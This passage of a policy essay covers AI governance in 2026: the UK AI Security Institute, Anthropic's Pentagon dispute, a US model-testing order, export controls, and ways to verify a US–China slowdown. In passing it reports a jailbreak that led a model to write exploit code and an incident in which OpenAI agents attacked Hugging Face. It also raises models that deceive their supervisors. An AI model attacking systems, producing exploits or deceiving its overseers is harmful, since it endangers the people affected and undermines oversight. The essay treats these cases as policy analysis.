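- The CBS News poll found that most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.
- In a poll of 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports, people had to choose between a careful approach that manages risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Only two in ten chose speed.

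A politician could use these polls to show either that Americans want to win the AI race or that they want to slow down. Most seem to want both, and only the Fox News poll required respondents to choose between the two.

#### The exit polls of November 2026

In an NBC News poll of voters in the midterm elections, 23% called the issue of data centres "crucial" to their choice for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor, Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. They say the question was about data centres alone, but Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it covered "AI and data centers". If it did, the answers don't show how much each mattered on its own.

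Pollsters expected to question more than 75,000 voters at polling places, by phone and online, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). The total of 56% is well below the figures for some other issues. In its report on the exit polls, CBS News (2026) says that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living.

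NBC News also asked voters to pick the country's most important problem from six options, which did not include AI. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) reports that 39% chose the economy and 33% the state of democracy, followed by immigration, health care, foreign policy and crime. A Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters before the election compared data centres with other issues. The Free Press Journal reports that opposition to data centres was strong, but voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

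## What happens when AI safety becomes a national security matter?

Governments have already handed much of the work on AI safety to security officials. Britain did so in February 2025, when it renamed the institute that tests advanced models. In 2026 the US government issued an order on model testing and twice restricted Anthropic's products. These decisions give campaigners focused on present harms and supporters of a pause some evidence of what to expect when security officials take charge.

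### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

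The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. The team studies, among other things, how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The government also promised closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

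The institute's remit no longer includes bias or freedom of speech. Kyle's letter assigned them to other programmes in his department, including one that supports projects to reduce discrimination by AI. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* points out that "safety" had also covered misinformation from chatbots and the wider effects of AI on society.

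Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both statements understate the change. Bias had never been the institute's main subject, but in early 2024 it published a test of bias in which a language model suggested different careers to similar teenagers depending on their parents' social status.

The harms-first side lost both a topic and the support of an institute that can test some models before release, which a programme that funds projects against bias can't do. But the new team does work on fake sexual images of children, where the evidence of present harm is strongest. The new remit prioritises harms caused by criminals over those caused by lawful institutions. A criminal misuse team would not have investigated the Dutch benefits scandal, because the tax authorities were running the fraud model themselves.

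Supporters of a pause lost little when AI safety became a national security matter. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that Britain rejects "the doomsayers and the pessimists". Ten days later, he warned in a letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this. Loss of control therefore stayed on the agenda of the AI Security Institute, which is now part of the Cabinet Office and describes its mission as understanding "the risks posed by advanced AI". The institute has no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

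### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which was using Anthropic's model Claude, wanted its contracts with AI suppliers to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that President Trump responded to the dispute in February by ordering all federal agencies to stop using the company's models.

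In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The designation required the military to stop using Claude and barred defence contractors from using it in their work for the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that officials have traditionally used such powers against hostile or compromised suppliers.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts:

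| Law behind the designation | Court | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal district court, Northern California | For Anthropic, August 2026 | Permanent injunction |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 | Designation remains in force for defence work |

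Judge Rita Lin in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also held that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to speak publicly about AI policy.

The D.C. Circuit did not dispute her conclusions but read the other law more broadly. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to refuse authorised military tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its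 claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

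The Pentagon had a real concern, since a commander can't depend on software that might refuse an order during an operation. But it could have addressed it by ending the contract and buying from another supplier. The designation went further and limited what other companies could buy.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November. Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018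 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Surveillance and autonomous weapons are among the main concerns of harms-first campaigners and people who refuse military AI, so both groups gained a powerful ally in Anthropic. The California ruling gives some protection to companies that criticise the government. But the dispute produced no new legal limit on surveillance, and the Pentagon can buy from a supplier that accepts its terms, as it did after Google left Project Maven.

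Supporters of a pause want people to be able to correct or stop an AI system, so they have reason to worry that the D.C. Circuit treated the developer's ability to alter its model as evidence of a security risk. The ruling is a problem mainly for a developer that wants to keep the power to withdraw a military system it finds unreliable. It probably doesn't threaten a safeguard against making nerve gas, because the Pentagon has no authorised need to remove one.

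### Executive Order 14409

While Anthropic was fighting the designation, the administration was preparing an executive order on testing AI models, which Trump signed on 2 June. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical version in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing, Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days.

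The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up the following system:

1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or support cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models".
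3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose partners for early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can improve their defences.

The 30-day period ends with the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

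TechTarget doubts that participation will be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies. These companies had just seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon's terms. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

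Supporters of a pause gained a formal procedure for inspecting powerful models before release, although Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. The procedure covers only models that are good at hacking, so it would exclude a model that deceived its supervisors or could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Developers can ask about models they are still building, but the access period depends on a planned release. Unreleased models like the one behind the Hugging Face attack could therefore go unreviewed.

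The order tells the government's civilian cyber agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better defences. An attack on a hospital's computers can harm patients now, so the harms-first side gained something from the order too, although it does not deal with discrimination, surveillance or work. That side gained little ability to check the tests, because the process is classified and agencies decide which researchers may see the results.

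### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration showed that it could block a model even without a licensing system. Anthropic had just released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

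- **9 June:** Anthropic released both models.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Unable to check nationalities, Anthropic suspended access for everyone.
- **26 June:** The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100, including federal agencies.
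- **30 June:** The department lifted the controls.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 became available worldwide again.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way to get around the model's safeguards. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) says the White House reportedly became worried about China's access to Mythos 5 because of Amazon's report.

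Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same weaknesses. Every model it tested could write the demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. If these results are right, the controls kept very little from foreign attackers. However, Anthropic was testing its own product and badly wanted the controls lifted.

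Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for joint research. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited Anthropic's commitments when it lifted the controls, and reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its promises.

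The executive order's ban on licensing therefore protects developers less than it seems to. It means only that the order itself does not authorise licences, and it leaves older powers such as export controls in place. Developers can legally refuse to show the government a new model, but they now know that officials can stop foreigners from using the model within days of its release. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to avoid a fight.

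Some people who fear extinction might have welcomed the suspension, as former Trump administration adviser Dean Ball suggested in remarks quoted by Kahn. It showed that the government could take a frontier model away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening if the company obeyed, which is part of what MIRI means by an off switch. But the controls did not stop Anthropic from training new models, and it launched Claude Sonnet 5 as they ended. The controls also depended on users' nationality, which does not affect whether people could lose control of a system.

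People calling for a pause may also have lost some of the AI companies' candour. A cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn said Anthropic had supplied the legal case against itself by describing its product as a munition. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank allied with Trump later used the company's warnings about frontier AI to support the Pentagon in court. If officials use warnings against the companies that make them, other developers have a reason to say less about what their models can do.

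The harms-first side gained even less. The suspension is a precedent for recalling an AI product, but its grounds would not apply to a hiring system that discriminates against Americans. The directive also excluded people by nationality, regardless of how they used the model. Export law often does this by design, but foreign engineers at Anthropic still lost access to a model their employer had built.

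### Do security arguments lower safety standards?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have used fears of an arms race and extinction to replace the military's traditional safety standards with weaker methods. Heidy Khlaaf, who blamed poor engineering for the Hugging Face attack, wrote the paper with Sarah Myers West, also of the AI Now Institute. They defend the traditional standards.

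According to Khlaaf and West, engineers should establish the safety of a dangerous system in three steps:

1. **Society decides how much risk it will accept.** Elected representatives, regulators and the public take part, while engineers only estimate the risk. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped to develop this approach during the Cold War. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.
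2. **Engineers turn the decision into a threshold they can measure.** On one common scale, a safety function in the top grade may fail at most once in every 10,000 times that someone needs it. One in the lowest grade may fail up to once in ten.
3. **The developer makes a safety case.** The evidence in it must show that a particular system meets the threshold for a particular use.

AI companies often leave out the first two steps. Khlaaf and West cite company frameworks that aim to stop models from causing "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or saying what probability of it would be acceptable. Instead, developers test what a model can do in general. Khlaaf and West compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no general test for vehicles. A model that solves puzzles well may still be bad at choosing military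 targets.

Weak testing can do great harm in war. Khlaaf and West describe an Israeli system that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians an attack might affect, but didn't account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. They also fear that low military standards will spread to policing, energy and border control.

This criticism fits the Pentagon's contract terms well, because "any lawful purpose" limits what the military may do with a model but does not specify how often the model may fail. It fits the NSA's new test less well, because that test measures how much a model could help an attacker. Engineers can estimate how often a brake will fail, but a hacker trying to misuse a model has no similar failure rate. Khlaaf and West accept that capability tests can be useful, though not as a substitute for a safety assessment. They name the UK institute among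 the bodies that have taken a similar approach.

Khlaaf and West's account of who is responsible is too broad. They say that "AI safety" proponents want the armed forces to adopt AI faster. That may be true of companies that sell to the military, but PauseAI and MIRI want to stop the development of the most capable models. Khlaaf and West also treat AI's autonomy as largely speculative, a view that was easier to defend before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Their evidence that companies have changed the meaning of terms such as "safety case" is clearer than their evidence of how far the military has lowered its thresholds in practice.

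Khlaaf and West want democratic institutions to decide how much danger is acceptable. This is close to the position of the people they criticise, since the October 2025 statement against superintelligence would have kept the ban in place until there was strong public support for lifting it.

### Secrecy and due process

Khlaaf and West warn that company secrecy hides how developers build their models and that military classification hides how armed forces use them. The executive order adds a classified test, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether its threshold is too high or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

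A decision is also hard to contest when the reasons for it are hidden, as the Dutch parents found. Anthropic had far more money and better lawyers than the parents, but it faced a similar problem in June because the directive did not identify the danger it was supposed to fix. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic says in its petition that the defence secretary did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

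Anthropic says the government should have the power to block unsafe models, through a process that is set by law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Courts can correct mistakes, but slowly. Nearly six months passed between the Pentagon's designation and the California ruling. The export controls lasted 18 days and ended in an agreement, so no judge decided whether they were lawful. A small company might have run out of money, or agreed to any conditions, long before a court heard its case.

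### Why give the job to security agencies?

Security agencies know a great deal about the dangers they test for. Only specialists can judge whether a model's advice on nerve agents would work, and many of them are in defence laboratories. The UK institute uses the Ministry of Defence's scientists for this reason.

These agencies also know things that others don't, such as which foreign groups are trying to break into power grids and what tools they already have. Some secrecy is therefore sensible. A published test of hacking ability could teach attackers something, and developers could train their models to pass it.

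Their third advantage is the power to act, which the bodies that warned about the Dutch benefits system lacked. The US Commerce Department stopped general use of Fable 5 three days after its release. If the model had been as dangerous as officials feared, even a month's delay could have been disastrous.

This defence is convincing for cyberattacks and weapons, but much less so for discrimination, where a spy agency has no special knowledge and may itself be using the system in question. Expertise helps only if officials consult the experts before they decide. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the government's testing office, have examined both its old and new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency order over one narrow jailbreak. Officials can also use security powers for purposes other than security. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon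 wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government.

Congress could fix some of these faults while still allowing quick action. It could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to give the developer written reasons within a few days. A judge would review any classified evidence in private, and the suspension would lapse unless independent testers confirmed the danger. Campaigners focused on present harms would still need a separate agency with the staff and authority to test for discrimination, and supporters of a pause would need a law that covers models before their release.

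## Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

According to the race argument, China will take the lead if the United States slows down, because an American law that delayed or stopped frontier models would not bind Chinese companies. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Whether he is right depends largely on how big the American lead is and how China would respond to a slowdown.

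### The race as a game

Suppose two countries must each choose whether to slow AI development or to race, without knowing the other's choice. In this table, the first number in each pair is how good the result is for your country, and the second is how good it is for the rival.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You race | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival slows, you get 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, you get 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow is unreliable here because each side gains by breaking it.

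So far the game leaves out the danger of racing. Suppose that the first country to race creates a probability *q* of a catastrophe that lowers both sides' payoffs by 10. If only one country races, its expected payoff is 4 − 10*q*. It would get 3 if it slowed too, so when its rival slows, racing is the worse choice once *q* exceeds 0.1.

If a rival races, it creates a chance *q* of catastrophe whatever you do. If you slow down, your score is 0 − 10*q*. If you race too, you add a further chance *r* of catastrophe, and your score is 1 − 10(*q* + *r*). Racing scores higher when *r* is below 0.1, however large *q* is.

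With a *q* of 0.2 and an *r* of 0.05, the results are:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| You race | 2, −2 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Each country now does best by matching the other, so the problem becomes one of assurance. If both slow, neither has a reason to start racing. But they can also get stuck racing, because neither gains by slowing alone, even though both would be much better off if they both slowed. With these numbers, a country should slow if it thinks the chance that its rival will slow is more than one in three. If *q* were only 0.12, that chance would have to be more than about 71%.

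Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, says the leading American AI companies see their rivalry as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. The situation he describes is closer to the second game, since in a true prisoner's dilemma a company would race even if it knew its competitor had slowed.

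### What the game leaves out

Governments act on their own estimate of the danger, which may be wrong. President Trump has called the companies' concerns a hoax, and a leader who puts *q* at 0.01 is still playing the first game. Better evidence of danger could therefore change a government's choice even without a treaty.

Losing the race is also merely disappointing in the game, but some people who put national security first think losing would be as bad as the catastrophe itself. If the loser gets −10 instead of 0 in the second game, a country should slow only if it is at least 91% sure that its rival will slow too. So two people can agree on the risk of extinction and still disagree about slowing down.

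Real governments also choose more than once. They can slow a little, watch what happens and speed up again. This makes cooperation easier because a country that cheats can expect the other to respond, but only if the other discovers the cheating before the cheater has won the race. A country that is well ahead may also be able to slow for a while without losing its lead. The game leaves this out because neither player is ahead.

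### How big is the American lead?

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A seven-month lead would last 14 months if the United States halved its pace while China kept up its own, and seven months if the United States stopped completely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes that slowing down would gain a year or two, which is probably longer than the United States could halt alone without losing its lead.

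This calculation assumes that China could keep up its pace without new American models to learn from. Amodei and others accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, an American slowdown would slow China as well, but nobody has measured how heavily it does.

Other measures give a different impression of the gap. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%. Qi says the gap has "narrowed" to that figure, but it was 1.7% in the 2025 edition, so it had recently widened slightly. The 2025 figure came from a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Voters may barely notice a difference that matters a great deal in scientific research or hacking.

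Tests on harder tasks show a larger gap. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5, the leading American model, 58 points on its index of model abilities. The Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had 45 and 44, according to a comparison that the Chinese company Xiaomi cited that month. But JPMorgan, quoted by Qi, considers both close to the American frontier and notes that they are free to download and much cheaper to run.

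These two are open-weight models, as many of the best Chinese models are. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. If that is still roughly true, a slowdown that covered only closed models would soon let models that anyone can download catch up. Companies also have unreleased models, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face in July, and measurements of public models don't show how far ahead those are.

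#### Computing power

The American lead over China is much larger in chips than in models. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports July 2025 figures from John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China. He expected Huawei's main manufacturer to produce about 200,000 Ascend 910B AI chips that year, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. The figures are old, and Moolenaar was arguing for tighter export controls. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China's chip industry was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

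China's models have stayed within months of the best American ones despite this shortage, so a lead in chips does not translate directly into a lead in models. But chips also limit how many copies of a model a country can run. If AI systems take over much of AI research, the country with more chips could run far more of those systems, and the shortage would hurt China more than it does now.

### The dispute over chip exports

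The Biden administration banned sales of advanced AI chips to China. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell China its H200, the predecessor of its best chips. The US government would take 25% of the revenue. According to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), Trump thought the sales would help American firms stay ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips.

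Moolenaar thought Trump had misread the competition. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports his claim that Huawei's apparent progress came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies. He expected Huawei's next chip to be worse because only Chinese factories would make it, and he took this as proof that controls were working.

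#### Approvals and deliveries

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. More than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon now links to the Chinese military. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* notes that of the four companies the committee named, only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when officials approved its chips.

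Far fewer chips reached China. None had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce official said shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, before it stopped shipping them. Bessent blamed a lack of Chinese orders. But companies had requested millions of chips, and Business Today reports that the Chinese government did not allow purchases until the middle of the year. It may have been protecting its own chipmakers.

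Both sides' predictions about the H200 are largely untested because China did not buy enough of the chips to become dependent on them, as Trump hoped, or to transform its computing supply, as Moolenaar feared.

#### Rented chips

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. It was unclear whether this broke American rules.

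In mid-November the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued an interim rule targeting remote access to GPUs. BIS (2026) unusually stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

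Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to customers from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 such chips would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in Sanders's bill.

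The rule can apply to chips a data centre installed years ago, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. It also requires licences for most advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

The rule counts computing power at each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company might avoid it by renting just under the limit at each of several unconnected sites. That would not suit one very large training run but could support many smaller ones. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had previously told companies that selling computing time was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law letting it control such access.

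The policies are hard to reconcile because the government that restricts access to more than 750 rented chips had approved direct sales of more than a thousand times as many.

#### What Congress may add

In Lau and colleagues' account, the rule came out during a scandal at Nvidia. They describe its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigning on 12 November and being reinstated 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board.

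Members of both parties want to use the annual defence act to tighten controls, and at the start of December they were still negotiating over provisions from four bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would require ways to check where exported chips are. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines, and the fourth bill is the BLADE Act. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both support adding some chip restrictions.

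American export controls on chipmaking equipment need other countries' cooperation. The Dutch foreign minister opposes an American bill to tighten them and says export controls are for his own country to decide, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

Export controls could make an American slowdown safer by widening the country's lead over China. But they also give China more reason to build a chip industry that foreign inspectors know little about, which would make an agreement to slow down harder to check.

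### Could anyone check that a rival had slowed?

Inspectors can't measure progress towards superintelligence directly, so most proposals for verification measure computing instead. Advanced chips are a convenient thing to monitor because only a few factories can make them. Four methods come up most often:

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip and where it is | Chips sold before the registry began, smuggled or made in secret |
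| Data-centre inspection | Whether the number and use of chips match what the owner declared | Sites that nobody declared; work done between visits |
| Power monitoring | Large electrical loads with no known explanation | Small or scattered sites; what the computers are doing |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and orders to deceive inspectors | Projects whose staff are loyal, frightened or few |

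Smuggling would make it hard to compile a complete register of AI chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Timing a chip's reply to a signal from a computer in a known place can help verify where the chip is. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second is at most 300 kilometres away. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to verify their chips' locations. The method works only if the chip replies, and it doesn't reveal what the chip is doing.

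**Inspections.** In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how a company has used its chips:

1. While a model is training, each chip occasionally saves a record of the numbers that the training is adjusting.
2. The developer gives inspectors an account of the whole training run.
3. Inspectors take a sample of chips and compare their records with that account.
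4. They rerun short parts of the training to see whether it really produces those numbers.

Inspectors could check a sample of chips instead of watching every chip all the time, because a large hidden training run would leave records on so many chips that a sample should include some of them. But the records could reveal trade secrets, and both countries would have to trust the computers that did the checking and the software that saved the records.

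A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts of power, including cooling, and would be hard to hide from satellites and grid operators. Sixteen H100s need only about 20 kilowatts, no more than a public charging point for an electric car, so their power use wouldn't stand out. Power use also doesn't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

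A frontier AI project that secretly broke an agreement to slow down would need hundreds of skilled people, any of whom might report it. But an engineer who informed foreign inspectors could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets, particularly in China. The agreement would have to protect whistleblowers, and they would have to trust that protection.

#### Proposals for an agreement

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Sanders's bill, and monitors those above 10^22. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so an unregistered group could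 hardly exceed that limit by itself.

The draft also bans research that makes AI more efficient, because such research would erode the draft's limits. This ban is the hardest part to verify, since researchers can develop an idea with a whiteboard and a few chips. Enforcing it would also require much closer surveillance of scientists than a limit on training would. MIRI thinks its plan could technically work if governments adopted it now, but says the political will does not yet exist.

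In a 2025 RAND paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues found six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If several methods were used together, a cheat would have to defeat all of them at once. However, nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

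A slowdown needs less verification than MIRI's proposed halt. If two countries agreed only to limit their largest training runs, inspectors could ignore small clusters and concentrate on the few companies that own tens of thousands of chips. They wouldn't have to catch every violation, because in the second game each side only needs enough confidence to make slowing worthwhile and enough warning to respond before the other side gains a decisive lead by cheating.

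The export rules may provide some of the tools for verifying a slowdown. Location checks and records of who rents computing power could help inspectors confirm that both countries had slowed, as well as help keep China behind. These tools currently operate for American benefit, though, and China would surely demand equal access to information about American data centres.

### Beijing's response

In September, China's government dismissed the American companies' calls to slow down. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Beijing called them "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Beijing had a specific reason to take offence, because in his essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead would endanger the world and asked for tighter chip controls.

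The Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, quoted several analysts who saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies want their competitors to slow down because their own lead is getting harder to keep. He predicted that no company would actually slow down. The analysts all agreed with the government, so the article is poor evidence of what Chinese officials say in private.

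Ma's complaint does expose a problem with the game, which gives both countries 3 if they both slow. An agreement that freezes the present gap would keep China in second place, so China might value it at only 1.5. With the same *q* of 0.2, China would do better by racing alone, which gives it 2, and assurances about American behaviour would not change that. The United States would have to make slowing more attractive, perhaps by offering chips or a share in the benefits of AI. Many supporters of export controls would reject such an offer.

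China is open to international rules for AI. In 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. It stresses developing countries' access to AI and a larger role for their governments. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance. El Balad reports that China and the Netherlands have jointly called for international rules on military AI. Neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 proposal would limit how fast companies train more capable models.

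Some influential people in China share Western researchers' fears about AI. A technical framework that Chinese authorities issued in September 2025 lists loss of human control among AI's risks. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence. These people do not decide Chinese policy, but American negotiators can talk to them.

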